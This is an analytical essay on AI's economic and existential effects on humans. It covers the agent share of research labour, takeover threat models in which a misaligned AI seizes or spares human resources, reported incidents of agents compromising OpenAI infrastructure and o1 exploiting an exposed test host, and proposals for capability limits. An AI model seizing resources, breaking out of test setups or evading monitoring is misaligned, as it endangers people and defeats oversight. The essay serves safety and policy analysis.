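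Agents already account for most of the hours worked. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in mid-August. According to Infobae, each researcher ran 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in October, or about eight per working day in a five-day week. If the two figures are comparable, people's share of the hours fell from about 24% to 11% in two months. Hours are an imperfect measure of work, since an agent may spend many of them on something a person would have skipped.

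People have handed machines much less authority than labour. According to the September report, people still decide what to research and which ideas and results deserve more work, and they make the final decision on expanding, pausing or releasing a system. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

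OpenAI's managers also used their authority when it meant interrupting training and research. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, they temporarily shut down a service used for training. For two weeks, they also paused one kind of training on the newest models intended for release. In August they restricted work on the Astra model because it might have dangerous hacking abilities, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Managers could still stop a particular project, but researchers soon put much of the computing power to other uses.

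This is good evidence that people can delegate most of the labour and keep the final say. It doesn't yet show whether they would keep the final say under competition, because the agents still need human help. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents remain weak at research judgement and experiment planning, and that work they appear to have finished can contain serious mistakes. While that is true, a company that removed its human researchers would probably do worse, so human control won't really be tested until human judgement no longer improves the results.

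The human lead in judgement shows early signs of shrinking. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, a coding agent from the same company, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Those who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people, but one researcher had "no confidence" that humans would stay ahead for long.

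OpenAI's leaders say they want people to keep the final say even then. In The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026), Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describe deciding what is worth doing as a key long-term role for people. But very few people might have that role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki expects that data centres could eventually do the work of whole companies such as OpenAI or Google under the direction of a handful of people. He called the resulting concentration of power "in some ways unprecedented".

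## Whether a more efficient AI would take the resources humans live on

People can lose control through falling wages, shrinking shares or delegated decisions while the law still protects their property. But an AI system with its own aims might take whatever resources served those aims if no court, army or rival could stop it. Efficiency doesn't give a system such aims or the strength to act on them, but it affects how much the system would gain by taking the resources.

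### Trade or seizure

For an AI that cares only about its own aims, taking a resource from people pays when:

value of the resource in the AI's own use > gain from trading with its owners + cost of conflict

The hectare in southern Europe from the earlier example could either feed about 10 people or run 2,000 machines. If each machine does as much work as a person, an AI that leaves the people there and buys everything they make gains at most the output of 10 workers, while one that takes the land gains the output of 2,000. Halving the machines' power use would raise the gain from taking the land to the output of 4,000 workers, but the people would still provide the output of 10 at most. As the efficiency gap widens, the AI gains more from the land and the people's labour matters less by comparison.

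The AI could also buy the land. If factories could turn a tenth of their electricity into food, 5% of the panels' output would feed the 10 people. If the people accepted food as payment, the AI would have enough power left for 1,900 machines, compared with 2,000 if it seized the land. Seizing the land would then be worse for the AI if it had more than a 5% chance of losing the fight and getting nothing. More efficient machines wouldn't change that threshold, because feeding the people would still take 5% of the electricity. But an AI that was certain to win would save that 5% by seizing the land, unless it had some other reason to pay.

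### Earth's share of the sunlight

An AI that could build in space would have far more energy available, so sparing people would take a much smaller share of it. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would probably leave people alone because it could get energy and computing equipment elsewhere, perhaps more easily in space, and keeping humans well would take almost none of its resources. The paper adds that even selfish humanity sets aside large areas of land for conservation.

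Earth's share of the Sun's energy is easy to work out. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with area πr², where r is its radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². So:

Earth's share = πr² ÷ 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² ÷ (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI built a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors surrounding the Sun, letting that light through would reduce the energy it collected by the same fraction. The loss would be larger if the collectors couldn't move aside as Earth travelled around its orbit.

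Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same figure to reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth $170 billion. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77, but he won't send a stranger $77 just because they ask, since being able to afford it doesn't make him want to. Likewise, an indifferent AI would achieve slightly less of its own aims if it left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

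Yudkowsky compares humans trading for sunlight with an AI to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77, which would work only if he couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage doesn't protect people's access to sunlight any better than it protects their wages. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who often gained more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them.

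Yudkowsky also points out that eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each use only 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about people could therefore keep them alive without leaving the planet. Plentiful resources elsewhere in the solar system would not give an AI a reason to spare people if it didn't care about them.

The argument assumes that at least one AI would want nearly all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky expects this partly because a company whose AI settled for a single solar panel in the woods would consider that AI a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into software and retrieve a hidden text. A fault in the test kept the software from starting, so the model scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new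 copy that printed the text.

The test is good evidence that training for hard problems produces persistent systems, but weak evidence that they would seek unlimited energy, since o1 was finishing a task people had given it and had no use for the network afterwards. The commercial argument is more persuasive because it requires only one ambitious AI among many modest ones, though that AI would also have to overcome any others that opposed it.

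### What an indifferent AI would gain on Earth

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, considers what an AI with no concern for people would do with Earth. It would harvest energy from both the Sun and living things, provided that the biosphere contained more energy than it took to collect. From memory, Soares estimates that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as that square metre receives from the Sun in a day.

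If Soares's estimate is right, burning all living things would give the AI about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. That one-time gain would be small for a patient AI, though perhaps useful to one in a hurry. His second reason seems stronger. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks getting rid of people would be easier than watching them forever.

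A commenter replied that watching people would also take few resources, because several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the person, and the AI would have such guards everywhere else anyway. This is a good answer if the AI already controls the planet, but a weaker AI might not be able to spare the guards or trust them to catch every attempt.

Soares points out that people still keep some horses, long after cars replaced them, largely because they enjoy having them. An AI that enjoyed having people around would keep them too, but Soares thinks developers don't know how to build one.

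### Whether a slight concern would be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's post that even very weak preferences matter because an AI would gain so little by killing everyone. Christiano estimated that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they doubt exist. Christiano thought it hard to be confident that an AI would have no such preference about the civilisation that created it.

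In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimated that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He put the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to spare people at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive would fail to protect them at about 20%. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance (85% × 80%) that an AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough to protect people.

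After allowing for stronger motives and other causes of death, Greenblatt estimated that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time and kill about half of all people on average. Besides taking the resources people live on, an AI might kill many people to gain power, and a weak AI would be more likely to need to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI that cared slightly about people would probably care in the wrong way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might copy everyone's mind into a computer, where the first person to master the system could rule forever. Or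 it might alter people to suit its other preferences, much as nature lovers might remove parasites from nature if they could.

This objection doesn't restore the original reason for expecting people to die, that the AI would want their resources. It also applies less to an AI that asks people what they want and leaves them alone if they want that. But a motive too weak to make the AI sacrifice anything might also be too weak to make it ask, and Greenblatt accepts that such an AI could boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter. Storing them as digital minds might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources, a thousandth of what preserving Earth would take.

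### Restraint as insurance

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them in case someone else cared. Suppose sparing them would use a billionth of its resources, and it sees a one-in-a-million chance that a more powerful being will one day learn how it treated people and take away 1% of its resources if it killed them. The expected loss from killing them is a hundred-millionth of its resources, ten times what it would use to spare them.

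Christiano suggests that the AI couldn't be sure it had really taken control, because someone might be running it in a simulation to see how it treats the weak, with a reward if it is kind. Greenblatt adds that it might later meet aliens who would give it something in return for humanity's survival. If several AI systems shared power, one that cared about people could also offer the others resources to leave people alone. Even a system with a small share of power could do this, since it would take only a billionth of the total resources.

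Soares considers some of these outcomes plausible, including one where the AI stores people's minds and sells them to aliens, but he notes that this isn't what most people mean when they ask whether an AI would leave them alone. Tiny probabilities can also favour either sparing people or not, since an AI could equally imagine a powerful being that rewards ruthlessness. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would have even a small motive to spare people at no more than 10 to 15%, counting possible deals with aliens. Greenblatt's figure is 85%, and a gap that wide shows how little evidence there is on the question.

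### Why early delay costs more

The sunlight calculation estimates what an AI would give up by sparing humans once it can use the whole Sun. But an expanding AI would begin on Earth, with existing mines, power stations and factories. Christiano therefore thinks that pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth are a much more important threat to people than a Dyson sphere. At that stage, the AI would have to accept a delay in its growth to keep the planet habitable.

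Shulman's energy budget from 80,000 Hours gives a rough check on that delay. Supplying all of it with nuclear plants would warm the Earth by something like 10°C. An AI that wanted to limit the warming to 1°C would have to stop at about a tenth of the budget, a little more than three doublings short. Making up those doublings in space at one a year would take more than three years, far longer than Greenblatt's estimate of a month. But solar power would add much less heat, and an AI might start building in space long before it reached the Earth's limit. The delay could therefore be much shorter than three years, though a month looks optimistic unless industry in space can double very quickly.

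How much an AI would lose by waiting depends on how patient it is. An AI that valued all future years equally and expected to use its resources for at least a billion years would lose about three billionths of their value by waiting three years. One that valued each year 5% less than the year before would lose about 14%. It would lose 0.4% by waiting just a month, which is millions of times Greenblatt's billionth. Greenblatt points out that impatient AI systems are also less likely to attempt a takeover, because much of the reward would come too late, and more likely to accept a deal from people.

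Competition can make delay a disadvantage even for a patient AI. Suppose two equally strong AI systems are expanding, and one pauses its growth to protect people. The table shows the paused system's share of their combined industry after the pause, assuming both then grow at the same rate.

| Doubling time | Share after a one-month pause | Share after a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 33% | 0.02% |
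| 1 year | 48.6% | 33% |
| 3 years | 49.5% | 44% |

Together, the two systems could still end up with nearly all the resources they would have had without the pause, since space would hardly have changed in a year. But the one that paused would get a smaller share and might lose a war. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

Soares doubts that such a contest would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead. In that case the winner could spare people while giving up little, and their survival would depend on whether it wanted to. If several systems stayed evenly matched, people could die even though every system would have preferred to spare them, unless the systems could make an agreement and check that the others kept it.

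### Thompson's case for restraint

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that self-interest could restrain an AI with no concern for people. In his example, an AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. As long as governments can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI buys what it needs. Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish.

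If several AI systems rule different areas, people can move to one that takes less. An AI that steals everything gets a large amount, S, in the first year but only a small amount, s, in later years, because many of its people have left. If it takes a moderate share instead, it gets T every year. With δ as the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's, it does better with the moderate share when:

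δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, s is 20 and T is 60. The condition then holds if the AI values next year's income at least half as much as this year's.

The same formula applies to a single AI that nobody can escape. People who lose everything have little reason to go on producing, so s is again small. The AI therefore acts like a dictator who taxes people but leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson expects the AI to be patient because a digital system has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term could make them more likely to plunder.

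In the bleakest case, an AI gets only one chance to deal with people. They can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc must then pay in advance. It will do so if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth more to it than leaving people alone. For example, if trade is worth 100 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 70, it pays if it values later delivery at 70% or more of immediate delivery. Thompson took this idea from a study of how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits who could easily have robbed them.

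All of these protections depend on people producing something that the AI can't produce itself with fewer resources. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI would have better uses for its time than making zinc. But the AI could use the workers' land and energy to run zinc-making machines instead.

Replacing people in this way changes the formula. Suppose that after stealing everything, the AI puts machines on the same land and gets 200 a year from them instead of 20. Theft then brings 100 in the first year and 200 every year after, while taxing people brings only 60 a year. Theft is the better choice however patient the AI is, and a more patient AI gains more by replacing people because most of the reward comes later.

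Competition between AI systems would also protect people less. A rival AI would have little reason to take in refugees from another AI if their work was worth less than their upkeep, especially since they couldn't bring their land. Trade on credit would stop once human goods were worth less to the AI than the trouble of buying them. In Thompson's model, the AI would then ignore people and leave them to live at subsistence level, but only because the model doesn't include their land among the things the AI could take.

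Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the worse the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way. But however strong their reason, they would have nothing to offer if the AI could take whatever they own and had no use for their work.

Thompson's argument is therefore strongest during the transition to full automation. In Binder's model, an automated economy takes several years to double for the first time. An AI that seized power in those years might still need human miners, technicians and electricians, and killing them would set back its growth. That gives people some protection for a few years, and perhaps time to regain control, but the protection ends once machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without human help.

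### Whether abundance would remove the conflict

If AI made everyone rich, there might seem to be little left to fight over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts material abundance among the possible benefits of rapid progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the hope that scarcity might largely disappear as a cause of conflict between states.

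The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal rejects this hope in *The Mirage of Abundance* (abstract on PhilPeople). He builds on the economist Fred Hirsch's work on the limits to growth and argues that even powerful AI can't end scarcity, so people will still have conflicting interests and reasons to misuse AI against one another. Scarcity persists partly because of what Hirsch called positional goods, which Tyssedal (2026) defines in *What is a positional good?* as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. For example, a city can build more flats, but it can't give everyone the one with the best view.

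Military power works in much the same way, because a state's safety depends on its strength relative to its rivals. If one country's economy grows tenfold while its rival's grows a hundredfold, the first is richer than before but ten times weaker relative to its rival. Writers since Thucydides have seen such shifts in power as a cause of war, as Rendall and colleagues note. They expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to make the shifts faster and harder to judge.

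The same reasoning applies to AI systems with aims of their own. Two of them could each have more energy than humanity has ever used and still compete for the rest of the solar system. Earth would be valuable in that contest because it already has industry. Some AI systems might also want Earth for its own sake, and Christiano gives the example of one that wants to turn this particular planet into a data centre.

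But conflicts of interest can be settled without violence. People usually compete for good views and high office with money or votes. Abundance could also make compromise easier, because both sides would have more to lose from a war. Tyssedal's point still refutes the claim that a superintelligence would leave people alone simply because there is plenty for everyone.

### Surviving without control

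If an AI left people all of Earth's sunlight, each person would have more than 20 million watts, thousands of times what people use now. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AI systems might well keep humanity alive and treat it decently, because doing so would take a tiny share of their resources and pose almost no risk to them. It also argues that this could continue indefinitely if the systems' values stayed stable.

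People could then govern themselves, raise families and live longer and more comfortably than anyone does today. But they would have less than a billionth of the Sun's energy and no say in how the AI used the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a future to life in a terrarium. People would also depend on the AI's continued goodwill, since they could not stop it from closing the gap in its collectors.

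## Moral claims to resources and rules that would reserve a share for humans

An AI that left sunlight for people would be giving up resources for their sake. People might also give up resources for AI if they came to believe that AI minds could have good lives and would get more out of the same energy. This could happen without any theft and while people still controlled every government.

### Wellbeing per unit of resource

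The philosopher Robert Nozick described an early form of the problem in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, which in its simplest form is the view that people should do whatever produces the greatest total wellbeing. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from every sacrifice than others lose by making it. Utilitarians would then seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to the monster.

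Suppose a person and a monster share 100 units of energy, and each unit adds 1 point of wellbeing if the person gets it and 10 if the monster does. An equal split produces 550 points, while giving everything to the monster produces 1,000. The person does better if extra energy matters less to those who already have a lot. If each doubling of energy adds 1 point for the person and 10 for the monster, the total is highest when the person gets about 9 units.

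Digital minds would weaken that protection, because once one mind has had enough, its owner can start another that has had nothing. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, made a similar point in 1984 when he argued that we can easily imagine millions of additional lives but can hardly imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at getting wellbeing from resources. They describe nine ways digital minds might qualify, the simplest being low upkeep. In their example, the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. The 10 kilowatts that an average American uses would run 500 minds at the brain's 20 watts each. On H100 chips, the same power would run only seven, using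 Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation and allowing for the rest of the server.

Designers might also make each life better. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave people more intense pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. An engineered mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst human pain. If wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, designers could make minds that want very little. A mind whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist would be satisfied at once, though some philosophers would not count such a desire toward wellbeing.

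A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human mind has a thousand years' worth of experience in one calendar year, but its speed doesn't give it more experience per joule.

In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a set of notes on the EA Forum, a reader objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two claims. The first is that one mind might matter more than a person because it gains more from each resource. The second is that a billion minds might matter more together, even if none has a stronger claim than a person. The second claim is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require a superhuman mind. Most people already accept that a country of a hundred million should get more famine relief than a country of one million.

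### Whether AI systems have any wellbeing

All of this assumes that AI systems can have wellbeing, which nobody has established. Dario Amodei has said "We don't know if the models are conscious" but is open to the idea, according to The Irish Times' *‘I apologised to Claude’* (2026). Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer interviewed in the article, takes the legal question seriously for future systems but thinks it absurd to urge people to be kind to present ones, which he compared to his toaster.

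In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that the architecture of present neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even a conscious system would deserve a person's rights only if it were a single subject that lasts over time and has good and bad experiences, and they doubt that a swarm of copies fits this description. Because their argument is about today's systems, it gives much weaker grounds for refusing resources to a future AI that closely imitated a human brain.

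Someone who doubts that AI has wellbeing might still feel pressure to give it resources. If there is a 1% chance that a machine can have a good life, and it would then get 1,000 times as much wellbeing as a person from each joule, its expected wellbeing per joule is ten times the person's. But maximizing expected wellbeing could also mean giving the energy to much simpler minds instead. Shulman and Bostrom note that if wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind, the greatest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds, perhaps no more complex than an insect's. Many people would take that as a reason to distrust the method rather than follow it.

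Developers could try to avoid the issue by building AI that isn't conscious. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, argues for this in *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness*, partly because it would spare companies from creating conscious beings to serve them and then adjusting those beings until they are content. But there is no agreed test for consciousness, so engineers couldn't be sure they had succeeded. The Center for AI Safety has proposed removing whatever might make AI systems worthy of rights. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *AI #197* that this would make the systems less capable and less aligned, and set them against people.

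### Prior human claims and limits on maximising

Some moral theories give weight to the fact that humans existed first. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and people have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing people. But the view also seems to imply that people have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of generations not yet born, so few philosophers accept it in a strict form. It also gives humans no priority over digital minds once those minds exist, because their happiness then counts too.

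People might claim a right to favour their own kind, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that earlier generations used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression. They add that an AI adviser or colleague could be more involved in someone's life than a human stranger on another continent, so an appeal to close ties wouldn't always favour the human.

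Many moral theories deny that people must maximise total welfare. They hold that giving away everything one owns is generous but not required, and that taking other people's property is wrong even when the taker would benefit more. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AI. A ban on taking property would rule out the most direct way to create such a universe.

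Humans could lose their share through taxes and elections, which is the most worrying part of Shulman and Bostrom's argument. Suppose a world government gives ten billion people 10 kilowatts each, then has to share the same power equally with 990 billion digital minds. Everyone's share falls to 100 watts. A person's body uses that much by itself, leaving nothing for growing food or heating a home, while a digital mind that runs on 20 watts would have 80 to spare. This could happen even if the government doesn't aim to maximise anything, as long as it believes that equal beings deserve equal payments and lets digital minds multiply freely.

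### Dividing resources so that both sides do well

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, or giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. To a utilitarian, the third is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They estimate that ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because even 0.01% of a future economy could make everyone extremely rich.

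If each side thought it had an even chance of winning everything, it would expect 50% of its best outcome from a fight and at least 90% from the deal. The deal also suits people who aren't sure which moral theory is right. Shulman and Bostrom would add measures against creating minds with terrible lives. Creating such minds is wrong under nearly every moral view, and humanity can thrive without doing it.

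The amount humans receive from a fixed percentage depends on the total available. For a population of ten billion, the table compares a 0.01% share with a guaranteed 10 kilowatts per person, or 10¹⁴ watts in all.

| Energy to divide | Total (watts) | Each person's part of 0.01% | Share needed for 10 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present use | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.2 W | more than five times the total |
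| Shulman's ceiling for Earth | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 80 W | 1.3% |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1,700 W | 0.06% |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 trillion W | 0.00000000003% |

Giving everyone as much energy as the average American uses would take about a quarter of a trillionth of the Sun's output. But 0.01% of everything machines could produce on Earth would be less than human bodies use. A share that small would therefore starve people if it took effect before industry had spread into space. A safer deal would guarantee each person a fixed amount at first, then switch to a percentage once the percentage was worth more.

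### Why a comfortable share is not control

Shulman and Bostrom say it is easier to describe a future in which humans and AIs both do well than to keep either side from later overriding the other's interests. If people held 0.01% of all resources, AIs would hold 9,999 times as much. If military strength roughly followed resources, people could not enforce the deal themselves. Shulman and Bostrom compare privileges for humans to the support that societies give to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The rhinos show the difference between comfort and control, because their safety depends entirely on what people continue to want.

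One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and to design their successors to want the same. This would turn the division of resources into a demanding alignment problem. Suppose developers kept replacing their models about eight times a year, as OpenAI has recently. If each new generation had a 99.9% chance of keeping the commitment, and nobody could repair a failure, the commitment would have only about a 45% chance of lasting a century.

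Designing minds to consent also raises a moral objection, since many people would be uneasy about parents who engineered a child to want what suited the parents. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have no neutral default, because they have to give an AI some set of preferences. They also suggest that designers could avoid the hidden inner conflict that such a child might suffer. This is a reasonable defence of giving AI a wish to respect human property. It is less convincing for minds built to accept a bad life, since their consent would not be evidence that the arrangement was fair.

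### Reserved land and sunlight

A legal reserve of land would keep machine owners from outbidding people for the means to live. Each hectare of cropland now feeds five people, so ten billion people would need 2 billion hectares for food. Supplying each person with 10 kilowatts of solar power would take another 500 million hectares, at the 200 kilowatts per hectare calculated earlier for southern Europe. If machines used all this land instead, it could supply about 6% of Shulman's ceiling for the Earth. The reserve would therefore be a noticeable sacrifice while industry stayed on Earth, but a negligible one once industry expanded beyond it. Making food in factories would greatly reduce the land needed.

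Owners might sell the reserve themselves. A law could forbid sales, but it would stop poor families from accepting offers that would make them rich, so they would have good reason to vote for repeal. A boundary around the land also can't keep out heat. If nuclear-powered industry elsewhere warmed the planet by several degrees, harvests could fail even on land that people still owned. A reserve therefore needs a limit on waste heat that applies to everyone.

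### Public ownership of compute

In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. If the public owned a large part of the compute, people could live on the income from it without working or holding shares, and voters could have some say over what the machines did.

The public share would shrink quickly without constant investment. If governments bought a fifth of the world's AI compute and then stopped, they would own only about 1% after three years, assuming total capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year. They could avoid this by taking a fifth of each new data centre. But public ownership protects people only if they can still remove a government that no longer needs their taxes.

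In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. If five countries each held a fifth of the world's compute, a coup in one would leave four-fifths outside the control of the coup's leaders. But spreading the data centres gives little protection if one company or AI system runs the software in all of them.

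### Limits on copying AI systems

Limits on copying would protect people's votes as well as their payments. If the recent growth rate continued, the number of agents that AI chips can run at once would rise from Epoch AI's estimates for 2027 to ten billion in about three to four years. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) makes the same point about copies that could vote.

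Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on reproduction and voting by digital minds by asking what rules people would accept for themselves. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, states would surely restrict it. They might require parents to set aside enough money to support each child, or issue permits under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves, each might have to share a single vote with their copies. Rules that would be fair to humans with these abilities should be fair to digital minds that have them. By the same reasoning, a fixed energy reserve for humans would require some limit on their numbers, since 10¹⁴ watts gives twenty billion people only 5 kilowatts each.

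A limit on the number of minds would be easy to get around, because an owner could run one permitted mind a thousand times as fast or build a much larger one. Limiting total compute would deal with both, but inspectors would have to find the data centres, and countries that refused to take part would gain a competitive advantage. Restricting AIs' votes would not limit their other kinds of influence. According to Hoel and Aguirre, at least four US states prohibit AI personhood, but Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. Hoel points out that American companies can spend money to influence elections.

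Hoel opposes nearly all rights for AI, arguing that rights exist to free their holders from control. Alexander and Simon (2026) disagree in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, arguing that US law could recognise an AI as a person and still require a switch that suspends it and saves its state, much as the law already balances one person's rights against another's safety. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Allowing suspension would mean that a right to exist could be honoured with far less energy, because storing a mind takes very little energy compared with running it. People would still need the practical power to use the switch.

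### Dividing space in advance

Almost all the energy in the solar system is still unclaimed. If humans had a right to 1% of the Sun's output, each of ten billion people would have about 20 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of races to grab resources in space, and want governments to start now on designing a legal framework for property claims there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but has no rules for dividing up sunlight.

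They argue that some agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. Suppose three countries each have a one-in-three chance of taking the whole solar system. Each would do far better with a guaranteed third than with the gamble, because a third is already more than any of them could use for centuries. Once one country knows that it will win, it gains nothing by agreeing to share.

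Even a country that had signed might break the agreement after it pulled ahead. A claim to sunlight is worth little to people who can't build collectors or stop someone else from building them. If the leading industry doubled every year and the others started ten years later, the leader would already have grown about a thousandfold. An agreement would be more likely to hold if it also shared the means of getting into space, or let every party inspect launches while there were still few enough to stop. Otherwise it would depend on the goodwill of the strongest party, as would the deal between humans and digital minds.

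### Agreed limits on capability

The other rules try to protect people from far more capable machines, while limits on capability would keep machines from getting that far ahead. In November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

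Their argument applies even to perfectly aligned AI, since people can't direct what they don't understand. Altman wrote that systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", in a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often report it as pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

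Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but found loss inadequate as the basis for a limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. The Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

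| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting loss alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning. When that training rewards the wrong thing, it can produce systems that maximize their scores instead of doing what people want. Tracking loss is still somewhat useful because, as Kaplan accepts, models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

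Kaplan would have companies test finished models, including their ability to evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies and make developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. That is longer than the average gap between OpenAI's recent releases, so it could slow development considerably.

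The larger disagreement is over who would enforce the limits. OpenAI proposes standards that companies would agree on among themselves, and Diario TI notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block training or release. Companies would find a law harder to ignore than a voluntary limit, but it wouldn't bind foreign developers, and better software keeps reducing the compute that a secret project would need.

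In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz discusses a plan by the computer scientist Boaz Barak in which well-aligned AI systems stay ahead of dangerous ones and help people monitor them. The plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak has no good way to set or enforce one.

Even if every developer obeyed a limit on AI capability, it would protect people only from machines too clever to supervise. It would not restrict the number of machines or how little energy they used. If the limit allowed AI as capable as a skilled professional, companies could still run billions of copies on less energy than people need, and wages could fall below what it costs to live.
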